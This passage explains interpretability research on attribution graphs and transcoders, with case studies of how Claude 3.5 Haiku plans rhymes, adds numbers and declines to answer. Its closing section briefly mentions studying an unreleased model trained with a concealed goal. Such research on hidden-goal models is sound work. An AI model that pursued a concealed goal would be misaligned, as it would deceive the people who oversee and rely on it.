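$J$ reads from layer 1 and has an activity of 2. It writes to layers 1, 2 and 3 before $B$ reads from the stream at layer 4. The products of its three decoder vectors with $B$'s encoder vector are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the virtual weight is 1.5. If $B$'s threshold is 1 and it has no other input, its activity is the same as the edge from $J$, which is 3. Suppose each unit of $B$ adds 0.8 to the logit, and each unit of $J$ adds another 0.3 directly. The edges are

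$$\begin{aligned}
A_{J \to B} &= 2 \times (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 3 \\
A_{B \to \text{logit}} &= 3 \times 0.8 = 2.4 \\
A_{J \to \text{logit}} &= 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6
\end{aligned}$$

and the logit is 3.0. The graph also makes a prediction. If a researcher changes $J$ from 2 to −2, $B$'s input becomes −3, which is below its threshold. $B$ falls to zero and the logit falls to −0.6.

### Pruning by influence

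Real graphs are far larger. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers need to find the nodes that most affect the output, including those that affect it only through other nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to one. In the example, $J$ supplies all of $B$'s input, while the logit gets 0.8 of its input from $B$ and 0.2 from $J$. The influence of $J$ on the logit is 0.2 directly plus $1 \times 0.8$ through $B$, or 1.0 in total. $B$'s influence is 0.8. $J$ therefore ranks above $B$, although its direct edge to the logit is only a quarter as large. If the matrix $N$ contains the rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

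$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. The researchers admit the thresholds are arbitrary.

They measure what a pruned graph loses with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from something other than errors. Pruned nodes count as errors. One prompt about an acronym shows the trade-off:

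| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers also group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but the researchers group them because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

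In the simplified graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and those features in turn activate others that promote "DAG". "National" has very little influence. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show.

The researchers did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. They therefore have no figure comparable to the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit, though that figure has problems.

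### Do the graphs predict interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their diagrams by steering features in the original model. They usually multiplied a supernode's activity by −1 and looked for changes in the later nodes and the output. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the graph has one route from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing the features on either route greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the features on the other route, as expected if the routes run in parallel.

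This evidence is weaker than it appears because the researchers held attention patterns fixed while steering, as they had when building the graph. An edge between two features is then almost certain to pass the test, because the test measures the same weights that produced the edge. If $J$ activates $B$ in the earlier example, suppressing $J$ will automatically reduce $B$. The informative results are the effects further along the path.

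The researchers also tried steering at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity rather than to zero. They think this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each graph, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. A feature's influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge or its activity did.

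Attribution graphs are less reliable for predicting the size of an effect or what happens many layers later. The researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (1 means that both models changed in the same direction) and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger CLTs were no better on this test and in some respects slightly worse, so adding features doesn't solve the problem. The researchers suspect that the mismatch arises partly because the local replacement model doesn't recompute normalisation, which would normally limit how much a change can grow.

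### What fixed attention hides

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output. These edges show that the model produced "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation could be seen as a step backward, since Elhage and colleagues had explained such cases in two-layer research models.

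The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph shows that features for "B" lead to the answer "B", but not how the model chose that option. The researchers then found three features that become active on correct answers, and steering confirmed that they matter. As in Chinchilla, the choice depends on where the model attends, which is harder to trace than the letter.

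Anthropic's researchers had already tried several ways of including attention in the graphs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report training sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and adding the resulting features to the graphs. These features located each movement of information more precisely, but they were often easy to guess from the old graph and did not explain why a head attended where it did.

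Jermyn and colleagues also found that single heads may be the wrong units to study. They trained a kind of transcoder whose features can combine the attention patterns of several heads in the 18-layer research model. When they restricted every feature to one head, two to four times as many features usually had to be active for the same accuracy. This suggests that the model spreads attention features across heads, much as it spreads concepts across neurons.

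### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a more direct solution. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the current token (the query side) and at an earlier one (the key side). If each stream is approximately a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features,

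$$x_q^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, v_j\right)$$

plus terms for biases and errors. Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activity and direction of a feature at the current token, and $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the earlier one. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the attention between the two tokens.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads carry each edge in the graph. A CLT edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This loses the main advantage of transcoders, because connections through the MLP layers are non-linear again and may hold only for inputs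 very close to the prompt.

Applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method gives a much better account of "Aunt Sally". One group of heads moves information from "Aunt" to "Sally". These heads attend to "Aunt" mainly because first-name features at "Sally" match features at "Aunt" for a title that comes before a name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers chose a group of these heads, between 3% and 10% of all heads, and removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what they read at "Sally". The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

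This has the same two steps as induction in the small research models, but the match depends on meaning as well as on exact tokens. On a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the researchers found both kinds of match. "Mary" at the end of the prompt matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and separate features matched the names of aunts and uncles. The account of the first prompt is incomplete because Kamath and colleagues did not examine how a token's position affects attention.

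They think they had to steer so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they fixed the attention patterns of the remaining heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough. Compensation between heads therefore complicates ablation in the production model, much as it does in GPT-2 small.

For the question about World War II, the responsible heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly in multiple-choice questions. Suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at A or C shifted the model's answer. In the graph, these features also appear to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features at the words of the question. But because of error nodes, the researchers couldn't trace in any detail how the question connects to the option.

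The method also led to an unexpected finding about true and false statements. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and it answers "No" for red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they don't. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance and discordance heads. When they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of this.

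The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Here the relevant features respond to numbers spaced five apart, and again there was no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum. Checking an answer may therefore use a different mechanism from producing one, but the researchers had only a few examples and regard the conclusion as preliminary.

The method explains attention scores better than attention patterns. The softmax normalizes scores across tokens, so a head may attend to one token mainly because something lowers the score of another. Researchers can find these inhibitory effects only by inspecting the other tokens by hand.

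Explaining attention has also not become a standard part of the open tools. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs and computing attribution graphs, but it still holds attention fixed, and they list attention as an important next step. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also responds to the lack of tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Its method finds small, readable sets of dimensions in which queries and keys match.

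### Errors and inactive features

Error nodes limit attribution graphs most on unusual prompts. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a disguised request for malware, with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what activated the features behind the refusal. The CLT's training data probably contained little text of this kind.

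Errors account for much of the influence on the output even for ordinary prompts. The replacement score measures the share of that influence that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths made only of features. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer research model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78, because completeness gives partial credit for every input that a feature explains, whereas one missing feature can break an entire path and lower the replacement score.

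Other failures leave no visible gap in the graph. By default, the graph contains only active features, so it omits features that matter because something has suppressed them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when a prompt contains a familiar name. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when researchers already suspect what to compare, but otherwise they have tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

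A feature can also be narrower than its label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but the CLT had none. The features became more specific as the CLT grew.

A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. This can leave, for example, a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports that absorption can affect transcoders as much as sparse autoencoders. Grouping features into supernodes hides some of these problems but makes it harder to check whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts.

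Ameisen and colleagues generally found connections that hold across all prompts hard to interpret, which is one reason they rely on graphs of individual prompts. Transcoders were supposed to make these connections easier to study, and the virtual weights do provide them, but many are accidental because millions of features share one residual stream. In the 18-layer research model, even some of the largest positive weights join features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. The researchers could reduce this interference by taking into account how often features are active together, or by studying a narrow task such as addition.

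### Whether transcoders learn the model's own mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP layer's output accurately but calculate it differently from the layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders made this risk much more serious. Different sets of sparse autoencoder features can all validly describe what a model's activity contains, but a transcoder is meant to show how the model computes something, so it is wrong if the model computes it another way.

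He illustrated this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number are enough:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features. He then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed an extra feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer at once. The original layer has no such feature. Memorising the input helped only because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over three.

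Olah tried to correct this using the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, each output responds only to its own input, but the memorising feature makes the three outputs depend on one another's inputs. Penalising the transcoder for differences between its Jacobian and the original layer's removed the memorising feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and does not claim this is the best solution.

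*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used a similar measure to compare the Jacobians of six Gemma Scope transcoders with those of the MLP layers they imitate, in open-weight Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The transcoders' agreement with the MLP layers came almost entirely from features that closely resemble individual neurons.

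This result appears to conflict with Anthropic's comparisons on its own models, in which transcoders clearly beat neurons on every measure of interpretability and graph quality. Both results can be true, because a feature may be easier to interpret than a neuron and still respond less accurately to small changes. The Jacobian provides little information about large interventions, such as those Ameisen and colleagues used, but it does test whether a transcoder has the right local connections, which attribution graphs depend on.

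CLTs can also miss intermediate steps in a computation because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small, hand-built network whose correct circuit is known. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph based on this CLT would show a single step, although the network computes the answer in two.

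The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors, and this length grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. If the decoder vectors are equally long, writing to nine layers makes the concatenated vector only three times as long as writing to one. The penalty may rise by even less because tanh levels off. Activating a separate feature in each of the nine layers would incur nine times the penalty of activating one. A CLT can therefore lower its penalty by computing more with early features, even if the original model does that computation in later layers.

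The evidence from full-sized language models is less conclusive. Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model, completes a list of verbs in a well-known software licence with "sell". The per-layer transcoder graph suggests that the model combines general features for lists of present-tense verbs with features for the licence, while the CLT graph suggests that it has simply memorised the text. The general verb features are also active on unrelated text, and steering them changes the form of the predicted verb, which favours the per-layer account. But nobody knows the true circuit, so the CLT graph could be correct for this prompt.

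Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar discrepancy in their Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Per-layer transcoders can obscure a mechanism by repeating features across layers, while CLTs can leave out a step that the model takes. Comparing both graphs for the same prompt, and steering any feature that appears in only one, would help distinguish these cases. Ameisen and colleagues published pairs of graphs for their 18-layer research model, but outsiders cannot make them for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

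## Reasoning, planning and arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a set of case studies that Anthropic published alongside the method. The researchers used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, responds to a range of short prompts. They tested each graph by steering features in the real model, and they chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects.

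The researchers call their cases "existence proofs" and admit that the sample is biased. One good example is enough to refute the claim that language models never work out an intermediate fact before answering, but it can't show how often the model does this, or whether it does so on the next prompt. The selection also favours simple mechanisms. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Readers who see only the published cases will probably think the model's computation is tidier than it is. Even within a case, the evidence shows that a mechanism contributes to the answer, not that it's the only one.

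### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98%. It could first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the Texas capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features related to Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the logit of "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", bypassing Texas.

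Suppressing the Dallas features also deactivated the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals but hardly affected the Texas ones.

They then replaced the Texas features with features from similar prompts about other places, such as California features from a prompt about the state containing Oakland.

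| Features that replaced Texas | Multiple of normal activity | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still contained "Dallas" each time, and a memorised link between Dallas and Constantinople is very unlikely, so the later part of the circuit must be able to look up a capital for whatever place these features represent. But the swaps don't show how much the normal answer depends on each route. The researchers set the Texas features to −2 times their normal activity and amplified the replacements, whereas patching in GPT-2 small inserts activity at its natural strength. The places that aren't US states needed the most amplification, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into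 this circuit.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that such overlap is normal in language models. On their view, parallel mechanisms of varying reliability combine to produce an answer, and any of several combinations may be enough. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the more general route.

In this case, the attribution graph mattered more than the choice of Haiku. Earlier studies had found evidence of multi-step recall in language models, and researchers from five organisations have since published replications and extensions of attribution-graph work on Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform. A researcher could also have guessed that Texas was the intermediate step and looked for it directly, so the graph is less useful here than in cases where the obvious guess is wrong.

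### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had wrongly expected it to improvise, writing most of the line and then choosing a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

The attribution graph for "rabbit" leads back to the newline token between the two lines. At that token, before the model has written any of the next line, features for the rhyming sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features later promote the second line's last word.

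To test this, the researchers steered the features at the newline and looked at how the model would complete "His hunger was like a starving":

| Change at the newline | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% |
| Suppress the rhyming sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
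| Replace the rhyming sound with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

Steering at each token in turn made the line end in "green" only when applied at the newline, the only place where the planning features were active. Later words must therefore get the information by attending back to the newline.

The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which lead naturally to "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. When they replaced the planned words with "green" and sampled the whole line 500 times, 73% of the lines ended in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the word they injected in 70% of cases.

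Injecting strong "green" features seems to do more than make the model mention green, since the word usually came at the end of a line that led up to it and the same steering failed at all other tokens. However, the injected word often ruined the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Injection therefore shows that these features *can* determine the ending. Suppressing "rabbit" in the original poem is better evidence that they normally do.

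The features are ordinary "rabbit" features, apparently the same ones that activate when the word appears in the input. Only their location and effect on the line suggest a plan. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. Even for the carrot poem, only 22% of sampled lines ended in "rabbit", while 34% ended in "habit" and 34% in "it".

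The study didn't look for planning in smaller models, so it doesn't show how capable a model has to be to plan rhymes.

### The same concepts in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, and these features are active in many languages. Separate features detect the language of the prompt, partly from its quotation marks, and select the right word in that language.

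Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The features with the most influence on the answer therefore varied more than the simplified diagrams suggest. The antonym features also seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, a crucial step that the graphs don't show.

Steering gave more direct evidence. The researchers changed the operation, the word and the language separately:

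- Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt produced "little" in English and the start of "minuscule" in French. The Chinese answer also became a word for "tiny".
- Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, produced the word for "cold" in all three languages.
- Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

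The first swap needed six times the normal activity, a large disturbance. But it began to work at about four times in every language, as one would expect if the three prompts share a mechanism.

The researchers then measured the overlap on a wider range of text. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of active features at one layer for two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

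$$\frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

so it is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to a language, while those in the middle layers overlapped much more.

More capable models seem to share more features across languages. An 18-layer model also shared features, but Haiku shared more, especially between Chinese and either English or French. With only two models, it's hard to know whether capability caused the difference. Each model also had its own learned features, which could account for part of the difference.

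Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models work internally in English. In Haiku, the concepts appear to be multilingual, but English is the default for output. The shared "large" features often have stronger direct connections to the English words, while output in other languages depends more on language-specific features.

### A diagnosis that the prompt doesn't mention

In the medical case, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly elevated. Haiku had to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

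The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active, including some that respond most strongly to the word. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating these pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure features. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two that the model suggested. A real diagnosis would include weighing an alternative, and features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

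Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features changed the model's question to one about decreased appetite, with the explanation that this would help identify gallbladder disease. This is stronger evidence than a merely worse answer would have been, because the new question fits the alternative diagnosis in the graph.

The symptoms were textbook ones, however. The researchers also gave Haiku the case of a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and it suggested asking about chest pain. They could trace the features for heart failure back to his symptoms, but the features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, received only weak input from anything in the prompt. They couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or just suggesting a question that doctors often ask.

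A model needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to answer such questions, so a very small one probably couldn't answer them. But the researchers didn't test how large a model has to be.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition allowed the researchers to check what each feature does far more thoroughly. They gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form "calc: 36+59=", and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign. The plot is a grid with one number along each axis, and its pattern reveals what the feature responds to:

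| Pattern | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical line | One of the two numbers |
| Diagonal line | The sum |
| Isolated point | A particular pair of numbers |
| Pattern that repeats every ten squares | Last digits |
| Smeared pattern | Approximate values |

Labels based on example texts can miss cases that the examples don't cover. The grid includes every case of this task.

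For 36+59, the attribution graph has two main pathways. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

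The researchers call the features for pairs of numbers lookup-table features, because each one appears to store an entry in an addition table:

$$(\ldots6,\ \ldots9) \to \ldots5, \qquad ({\approx}36,\ {\approx}60) \to {\approx}92$$

The two results determine the answer only when combined. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can therefore be several units off without causing an error, and the model never has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens.

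When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. But their graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. The model's explanation can differ from its method because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do addition through a separate process. We often assume that a person who can't explain a method doesn't understand it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that such inferences are unreliable for language models, whose abilities to do something and to explain it may depend on different mechanisms.

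The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of 38 or 39 minutes had begun at minute 6 and so should end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

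In the citation, the model gave "995" a probability of 98.6% after the initial "1". Suppressing the lookup feature changed the most likely answer to 1997, at 55%, followed by 1993, at 22%. When the researchers also added the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the most likely answer became 1998, at 67%, as expected from the addition table. The wrong answers remained in the 1990s, which makes sense if the model still had a good estimate of the year.

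The researchers couldn't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it chooses the numbers to add. This may well be the harder part of the task.

Sums can also be steps in a longer calculation. For "(4 + 5) * 3", Haiku correctly gives 27, although the lookup feature for 4 + 5 promotes "9" directly. Other features detect that the sum must be multiplied by something and help activate the lookup feature for 3 × 9. One feature seems to mark 9 as an intermediate result and slightly suppresses it as the answer. But the strongest inputs against "9" were error nodes, so the graph doesn't really explain why the model doesn't output it.

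The evidence for addition depends less on individual prompts than the evidence in the other cases, because Ameisen and colleagues also used the transcoder's prompt-independent weights to study the addition of small numbers.

### What open models had already shown

Researchers had already seen some of this in open models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 30, for example, matches two rules, a pattern for the result "005" and a range from 4 to 6. The ten numbers it promotes most strongly include "5", "005" and "05", but also "948" and "891", which fit neither rule. A single neuron therefore matches its rules only imperfectly, and the model has to combine many neurons to get a reliable answer.

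*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, gives a more orderly account of three mid-sized models, including GPT-J. In these models, numbers lie along a generalised helix, a curve that goes round several circles at different rates. On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ has the angle $2\pi a/T$. The models add two numbers with what the researchers call the Clock algorithm, which combines their angles. The underlying identity is

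$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

On a circle with a period of 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit. So 36 lies six-tenths of the way round, and 59 nine-tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. A circle with a period of 100 gives the last two digits in the same way.

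Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models do this because it's more accurate than adding sizes along a straight line. Their preliminary results suggest that noise would make GPT-J considerably less accurate with a straight line. Haiku's estimate of "near 92" is similarly imprecise, and the last-digit pathway corrects it.

Researchers therefore already knew that language models add with simple rules and represent numbers periodically. The attribution graph added an account of how the rules connect, tracing a path from the two numbers, through the lookup features, to separate estimates of the size and last digit, and then to the answer. It also led the researchers to find the same lookup feature active in citations and tables.

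Two-digit addition didn't require a model as capable as Haiku, but the *Polymer* example may have, because it also requires information about roughly when the journal began.

The accounts still differ on the central step. The Clock algorithm calculates the last digit by combining angles, while Haiku's graph shows the model looking it up in a table. Both accounts could be right, since they describe different models. But the lookup features may be partly a product of the transcoder, which could have memorised common cases as the one in Olah's toy example did. The *Polymer* experiment shows that Haiku responds to the lookup features as the graph predicts, but it doesn't show that the model's MLP layers contain a table.

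### Counting characters to break a line

A later study of Haiku suggests how the two accounts could fit together. Many text files break their lines at a fixed width, and models trained on them learn to predict where the breaks come. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Haiku does this when it receives tokens rather than individual characters. If the current line has $c$ characters, the maximum width is $w$, and the next word adds $n$ characters, the model should start a new line when

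$$n > w - c$$

When given prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line, whatever the width.

The researchers first used patching and probes (simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from the model's activity) to look for the mechanism that predicts line breaks, but made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained the probes on quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. An attribution graph then showed them what to look for. Features for the current position and the previous line's width activate features for the number of characters left. These combine with features for the likely next word to determine whether the model predicts a new line.

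For a closer analysis, the researchers used a different dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that track the position in the line. Each responds to a range of positions, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges get wider further along the line. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons in animals' brains that respond to particular locations.

They then averaged the residual stream at each position from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features act as markers along this curve, with two or three active at a time. The curve is a compromise between a single straight direction, which would not separate the positions clearly enough, and a separate dimension for every position, which would use too much of the model's capacity.

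To estimate the space left, some attention heads compare the curve for the current position with a similar one for the line width. Their QK matrices rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular distance. The principle is easiest to see if one pretends that both curves are circles. Let $u(c) = (\cos\theta c, \sin\theta c)$ represent the position, define $u(w)$ in the same way for the width, and let $R$ be a rotation by $-\theta d$. Then

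$$u(c)^{T} R\, u(w) = \cos\big(\theta\,(w - c - d)\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $d$ characters are left. (A full turn of the circle would give the same value, but the real curves have more dimensions.) Several heads with different values of $d$ give a precise estimate together. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a simple linear boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

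The researchers used the attribution graph to identify the quantities being compared, but the graph could not show why the attention heads attend where they do. To explain that, they worked out the comparison from the heads' weights, much as Elhage and colleagues had done in two-layer research models.

Two interventions support the role of the curve. When the researchers removed its dimensions from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the apparent position in a line of 42 characters by subtracting the average activity for the original position and adding the average for another:

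$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

This change within the six dimensions was enough to alter where the model broke the line. The averages come from natural activity on other texts, so this test is gentler than multiplying a feature by eight or ten.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that features and curves can sometimes be equivalent descriptions of a computation. Haiku's lookup features for addition might likewise be a discrete description of a continuous calculation such as the Clock algorithm. Nobody has shown this for Haiku, but researchers could test it by looking for a helix in its representations of numbers and rotating it. The geometric description has fewer pieces, but finding it takes a lot of work and is practical mainly for quantities researchers already know how to measure.

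Studying line breaks did not require Haiku either. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can predict them with enough context, and an earlier study found this ability in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the setup on open models, finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

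## Refusals, hallucinations and hidden goals in developers' own models

A model can learn to add numbers or write rhymes from ordinary text, but it learns to refuse dangerous requests or admit ignorance mostly through fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a developer turns the model into an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues traced several behaviours of this second kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, and one more in an unreleased model with a concealed goal. Other researchers had already found related mechanisms in open-weight models using different methods.

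### Declining to answer by default

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, Haiku correctly apologises and doesn't name one. In the attribution graph for the start of the apology, sports features promote the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features usually activate when the assistant lacks information or questions a user's assumption.

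Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, so Haiku seems to decline by default. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen this tendency. They also seem to be active by default, because a general feature for first names helps activate them.

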